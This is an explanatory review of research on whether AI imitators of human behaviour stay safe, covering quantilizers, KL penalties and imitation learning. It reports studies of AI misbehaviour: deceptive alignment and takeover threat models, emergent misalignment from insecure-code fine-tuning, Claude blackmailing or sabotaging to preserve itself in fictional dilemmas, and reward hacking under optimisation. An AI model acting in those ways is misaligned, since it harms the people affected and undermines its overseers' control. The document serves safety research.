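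The point about beliefs is weaker for language models, because their training text includes a lot about how companies train and release language models. A model can learn these facts just by predicting text, although applying them to its own output is a further step. The condition about goals is harder for a pure imitator to meet. Hubinger and colleagues thought a goal that outlasts parameter changes would most plausibly arise when the training task rewards planning across episodes. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's predictions don't change what comes next. Deceptive alignment therefore seems less likely in a pure imitator than in a system that learned from rewards on long tasks, but nobody has ruled it out.

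Cohen and Hutter also reject three other arguments. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a component directing the model's attention would seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might suspect that intelligent beings were supplying its data, and so let them steer it. Gwern Branwen described a scenario in 2022 in which a model continues a story about an AI takeover as if it were the AI.

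### Planning inside language models

Since 2025, researchers have shown that some language models plan. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before starting the second line, the model had internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit". It ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". However, Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a pure imitator, so its planning might have come from training after the imitation stage.

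In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared the base model, which has had only pretraining, with a version trained further to follow instructions. They counted a model as planning if it represented a later word in advance, and if suppressing that representation changed the words in between and removed the later word. Of 60 short programming problems that the instruction-trained model could solve, they found that it planned on 13 and improvised one word at a time on 11. The other 36 didn't clearly fit either label.

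The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. When it failed, it had often planned, but badly. One problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high. The base model planned for the correct formula and a wrong one at the same time, then wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, it wrote the correct formula. They concluded that instruction training refines planning but doesn't create it.

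Planning also improves with size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model needs to anticipate "accountant" to continue with "an" instead of "a". A model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen examined the internal workings of only the instruction-trained versions, but the base versions did slightly better on this task. Longer plans were rare, and even the large models seldom planned a line of verse around its rhyme. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task.

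So pure imitators can plan, as Krueger and Yudkowsky expected. But the Gemma base model was planning how to finish a piece of code, which it was trained to do. Neither Nainani and colleagues nor Hanna and Ameisen found a goal that a model carried from one task to the next, and neither team tested whether a model would hide a goal.

### Small errors over long tasks

An imitator with no goals of its own can still fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in use. This shift can happen because the world changes after training, or because the imitator's mistakes lead to situations that the human never got into.

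Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to recover from the edge. If the model drifts to the edge, it has no examples to imitate and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much worse than the human an imitator can perform. If the model departs from the human's choice with probability ε in the situations the human encounters, and each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over T steps the model's total penalty can exceed the human's by up to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 100² × 0.001, or 10.

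The square appears because a longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake and more steps over which the mistake can last. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back, about 9.5% of 100-step drives will fail. A failed drive spends about half its steps off the road on average, so the average across all drives is 4.9 steps off the road. That is within the limit of 10, but far above the 0.1 expected if each mistake lasted only one step.

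Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the model drive and have the human label each situation it reaches with the right action. Developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. The model's extra penalty compared with the human's then grows roughly as uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong move can add to the penalty if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the human can put things right almost at once, u is about 1. With an error rate of 0.001, the extra penalty is then about 0.1 over 100 steps and about 1 over 1,000 steps. The upper limit for the uncorrected model over 1,000 steps is 1,000, the worst possible score.

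Some mistakes can't be corrected. A human can show the model how to steer back from the edge of the road, but no demonstration will help once the car has gone over a cliff. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The remedy also needs a human who knows what to do in every situation the model reaches, and there may be no such person if the model works much faster than people or knows much more than they do.

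Language models face the same problem, because each word they write becomes part of the context for the next. They have some advantage over the driving model, since human text contains many mistakes followed by corrections. The formulas also give the same weight to every departure from human behaviour, but an imitator that departs from it is much more likely to write nonsense or crash a car than to take over the world, which would require a long series of competent steps.

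### What a model learns from its examples

Outside its training data, though, a model may behave consistently in a way its examples never showed, rather than fail at random.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic answers to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. It did not appear when the code was secure or when the conversations presented the insecure code as educational.

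The educational version suggests that the security holes alone did not cause the effect. A person who gives someone dangerous code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, while a teacher who provides it on request is neither. The models seem to have picked up the character their examples implied. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews later work and reports that researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, traced it to representations of personas inside the models, and found that a broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn than the narrow habit. It also cites an objection that training on such narrow data is unrealistic and that developers should mix in harmless examples.

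These models had received other training first, so they were not pure imitators, but the fine-tuning itself was imitation. The result supports part of Krueger's argument. Cohen and Hutter expect a learner to reject a simple but false description because it doesn't fit the data. Here the examples covered only code, so they all fit the description "behave badly in general". Pretraining on a wide range of human text leaves far fewer gaps of this kind, but it still doesn't cover what people would do with the power to take over the world.

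Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fine-tuning to improve behaviour instead. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could protect itself or reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples, most of which Claude had written, and measured how often it still misbehaved:

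| Examples used in fine-tuning | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, even in dilemmas much like those in the test. Showing it the reasons as well worked far better. The examples least like the test were those in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but they matched the best result with a small fraction of the text, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped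 a step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the original misbehaviour. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and they think that in these unfamiliar dilemmas the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

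The models in these tests were not pure imitators either. But if the explanation is right, the blackmail came from imitation, much as in Branwen's scenario of a model continuing a story about a dangerous AI. Cohen and Hutter dismissed that scenario because human authors don't know how to take over the world, so their stories can't contain a plan that would work. That is a good reason to doubt that such a story would lead to extinction, but it doesn't rule out blackmail, because many authors could write a convincing threat and a model with access to a real email account could send it.

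## Quantilizers and other ways to stay close to human behaviour

A developer who wants better results than people usually get needs some way to tell good actions from bad ones, such as a score. But Cohen and Hutter consider systems that maximise a score dangerous. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which uses a score to choose among actions that people might take but doesn't search for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would choose trades regardless of whether they caused a crash, whereas a quantilizer would be unlikely to cause one, provided that human traders rarely do.

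### Choosing at random from the top tenth

A quantilizer needs a score for each action, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which is a trusted spread of actions, usually human ones. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. If D(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability

Q(a) = D(a) / q

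when a scores above the cutoff, and never when a scores below it. An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains.

Suppose a charity wants to raise money, the score is the amount raised, and q is 0.1:

| Plan | Amount raised | People | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Grant application | $20,000 | 7.9999% | 79.999% | 0% |
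| Sponsored run | $5,000 | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| Bake sale | $500 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer usually applies for a grant, which is better than what most people would do. Its chance of committing fraud rises from one in a million to one in 100,000.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, because the rule divides its human probability by q or gives it less than that. A limit on harm follows. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

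expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a) / q] h(a) = (1/q) × the expected harm from human behaviour.

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives the same protection with a higher expected score. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under human behaviour, all the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then exceed the limit. Among the rules that never do this, the quantilizer scores highest because it makes the best-scoring actions the full 1/q times as likely.

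The limit applies to a single choice. A disaster might require ten particular moves in a row, each of which people make a quarter of the time, so that people cause it about once in a million attempts. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each move separately, the limit on the whole sequence becomes a 10¹⁰-fold increase in probability, which guarantees nothing. If the dangerous move has the highest score at every step, it fills the whole top tenth each time, and the disaster is certain. Choosing among complete ten-step plans restores the tenfold limit but gives the score less influence over each step. Choosing step by step is less worrying when each step carries its own separate harm, because the total harm then rises at most tenfold.

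Quantilizing also helps least with the problems people most need help solving. Suppose that one human plan in a billion would cure a disease. A 0.1-quantilizer has a chance of at most one in 100 million of picking that plan. For the plan to be the likely choice, q has to be around one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

One criticism is that a quantilizer is no different from a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. In a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, a plan from the top fraction q should turn up in the first 1/q entries or so, and giving its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer that can send only that many bits can therefore score about as well as the quantilizer. For q = 0.1 the limit is 3.3 bits, and for q = one in a billion it is 30 bits, or about four typed characters.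 Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers add nothing.

But the comparison measures how high the two systems score, not how much harm they do. A 30-bit message could be enough to start a destructive program. The quantilizer offers some protection because people hardly ever start such programs, while a limit on message length offers no such protection. This gives the quantilizer a real advantage at q = 0.1, but little of it is left when q is one in a billion.

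Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the acceptable level of risk a "knob" that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds other agents. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This answer is less convincing now than it was in 2015, because building reward-trained agents has become ordinary work for many engineers.

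### Quantilizers in practice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to get out of a valley to a finish line, but the score measured how far right it was. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forward but scored points for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which players could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each game, Carey ranked recordings of human play by score, kept the top fraction and trained an imitator on those.

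In all three games, reward-trained systems got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave any guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer had 38 of the 380 recorded pinball games to learn from, which may partly explain the pinball result. The tests are decent evidence against maximising a bad score, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to plain imitation.

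Carey also showed that the guarantee limits harm but doesn't protect the good that people's actions do and the score leaves out. Suppose human behaviour does an average of 10 units of unscored harm and 11 of unscored good. A 0.1-quantilizer might do 100 units of harm and none of the good. Carey proved that if the unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

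Developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer can win only if it is among the N, so this makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be if the model produced just one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality can first rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots. As N grew, the winning actions were increasingly ones whose scores were too high. The paper tests a remedy close to quantilizing that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates. With 75 candidates, some settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks 8 or 9 percentage points above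 the unaided model's 43.8%, but selecting only very weakly for high scores lost most of that gain.

### Penalties for leaving the pretrained model

When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, they commonly use a looser restraint. They subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the KL divergence from the pretrained model:

reward − β × D(trained model ‖ pretrained model),

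where β sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model comes first, so actions that the pretrained model considers nearly impossible are expensive.

The KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer from its base distribution is at most log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. But limiting a policy's KL divergence to 3.32 bits doesn't limit each action in the way a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average. If the base distribution takes an action one time in a million, a policy within the KL limit can take it about 20% of the time, while the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 times.

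This matters if the reward is sometimes wildly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are much more common than on a bell curve. They proved that some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the pretrained model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, so the result is mainly a warning about rewards that developers might use later.

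Even a perfect reward model would leave another difficulty, because developers want the model to stay close to people but measure its distance from an imitator. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two distances can be very different. Cohen and Hutter, the two leading defenders of pure imitators, are both co-authors, so they are also among the critics of this way of using them.

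An imitator can do almost perfectly in training and still give a 1% chance to an action no person ever takes. A policy that always takes that action has an infinite KL divergence from human behaviour, but a divergence of only 6.64 bits from the imitator.

### What happens after an unprecedented event

The main theorem in the paper shows that the problem need not shrink as the data grow, even though more data would improve that imitator. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and programs that predict people badly lose weight as evidence comes in.

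Now suppose something happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any score short of the maximum, some policy beats that score while its total divergence from the imitator, from then on, is less than

K(event) + K(score) + K(target) + d bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies x. The target is a number that sets how high a score to reach, and d is a constant that accounts for the planning code.

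The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts that the person will maximise the score. The twin's code is longer by only the extra bits in the formula. Since the event has never occurred, the twin has made the same predictions as the original, so human data cannot lower its weight relative to the original's. If the extra code is 300 bits long, the twins together keep at least about 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the imitator's total weight. When the event comes, the imitator therefore gives at least that much probability to score-maximising behaviour, and a policy that switches to such behaviour incurs a one-time penalty of at most 300 bits.

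More human data can cover more simple events, but there are always others that haven't happened yet, and these could be as mundane as the clock reaching a round number. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

A chance of 2⁻³⁰⁰ is harmless in a pure imitator, which would never act on it in practice, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation. They replied to Krueger that evidence quickly defeats a false description of people, which is true as long as the false description differs from the true one in its predictions about something people have already done. Reinforcement learning gives the system a reason to seek out the tiny share of probability that the evidence never affected. An allowance of 0.01 bits per token looks strict, but it adds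 up to 300 bits over 30,000 tokens, and a policy can behave normally while the allowance accumulates. By contrast, a 0.1-quantilizer that chose a whole plan at once could raise the 2⁻³⁰⁰ chance by at most a factor of ten.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Nobody can build the idealised imitator, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Cohen and colleagues reply that the imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

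### The silent teacher

To look for signs of the problem in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that played a teacher in a written conversation. The pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, served as both the student and the imitator. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. Over a 256-token conversation, the teacher had a total KL allowance of 10 nats (14.4 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (28.9 bits) in others.

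The teacher learned to say nothing, which tended to make the student say nothing too, and the program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up most of the allowance. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With the larger allowance, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and more reward. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the teacher with the 14.4-bit allowance 84.7% of the time, and to the one with the 28.9-bit allowance 88.7% of the time.

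An allowance of 14.4 bits is enough for a policy to regularly do something the imitator does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from people than from the imitator. When conversations were longer but the total allowance was the same, empty replies stayed about as common under the smaller allowance and became more common under the larger one.

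A silent teacher is much less serious than a takeover, and the experiment doesn't test the most alarming part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises the score, so the result doesn't confirm that near-maximal policies are simple enough for an imitator to assign them significant probability. The teacher also didn't wait for an unprecedented event before going silent. The experiment involved only a handful of runs, and the researchers discarded one because the policy had learned too little. It does show that a real pretrained model can assign simple, unhelpful behaviour enough probability for reward training to find it.

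### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the penalty and change the imitator. The one they recommend, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), asks a human when it is unsure. It works as follows:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the human by how probable they are, given everything the human has done so far.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the more probable ones.
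3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the hypotheses disagree. With the leftover probability, it lets the human choose.

Suppose two hypotheses remain, one predicting "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, and the other predicting "tea" 20% and "coffee" 80%. The imitator says "tea" 20% of the time and "coffee" 40%, and asks the human the other 40% of the time.

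If the true description of the human is among the hypotheses it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any policy within b bits of the imitator is then also within b bits of the human, so it will never do something the human would never do. A twin from the theorem may predict a seizure of power after some strange event, but while the true hypothesis gives that seizure zero probability, the twin can only make the imitator ask, not attempt it. The same is true of a learned optimizer hidden inside one of the hypotheses.

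How reliable this is depends on α and on w, the weight that the true description had at the start. The true description stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to a hundredth of w gives 99%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that questions become rare. If the imitator asks with probability θ at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

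A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. This is finite but can be absurdly large. With two actions, w at one in a million and α at a hundredth of that, it comes to about 5 × 10³¹.

In a toy example, the imitator did much better than that. It chose restaurant features for a travel agency's three fussy clients. It considered about half a million hypotheses about how the human agent would choose. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left.

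People disagree about whether the number of questions would stay manageable for a powerful system. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the method, a commenter imagined many treacherous hypotheses that each behave well until a different moment, so that each might take a separate question to expose. If a treacherous hypothesis can be 100 bits shorter than the true one, there could be around 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Cohen expected the treacherous ones to be longer, if anything, since they have to compute both what the human would do and when to betray. The commenter replied that a program can sometimes be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example when it first computes that subroutine from something simpler. They didn't settle the disagreement, and whether the method could ever be practical depends on it.

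The guarantee also assumes that the true description of the human is among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice on how to estimate w. No one knows how to run the method at the scale of a language model either. Training several models and asking a human when they disagree might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility.

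Finally, a human has to be available to answer. The toy imitator asked for help on about 1.5% of its steps. If it worked a hundred times faster than the human and asked at the same rate, it would spend about 60% of its time waiting for answers.
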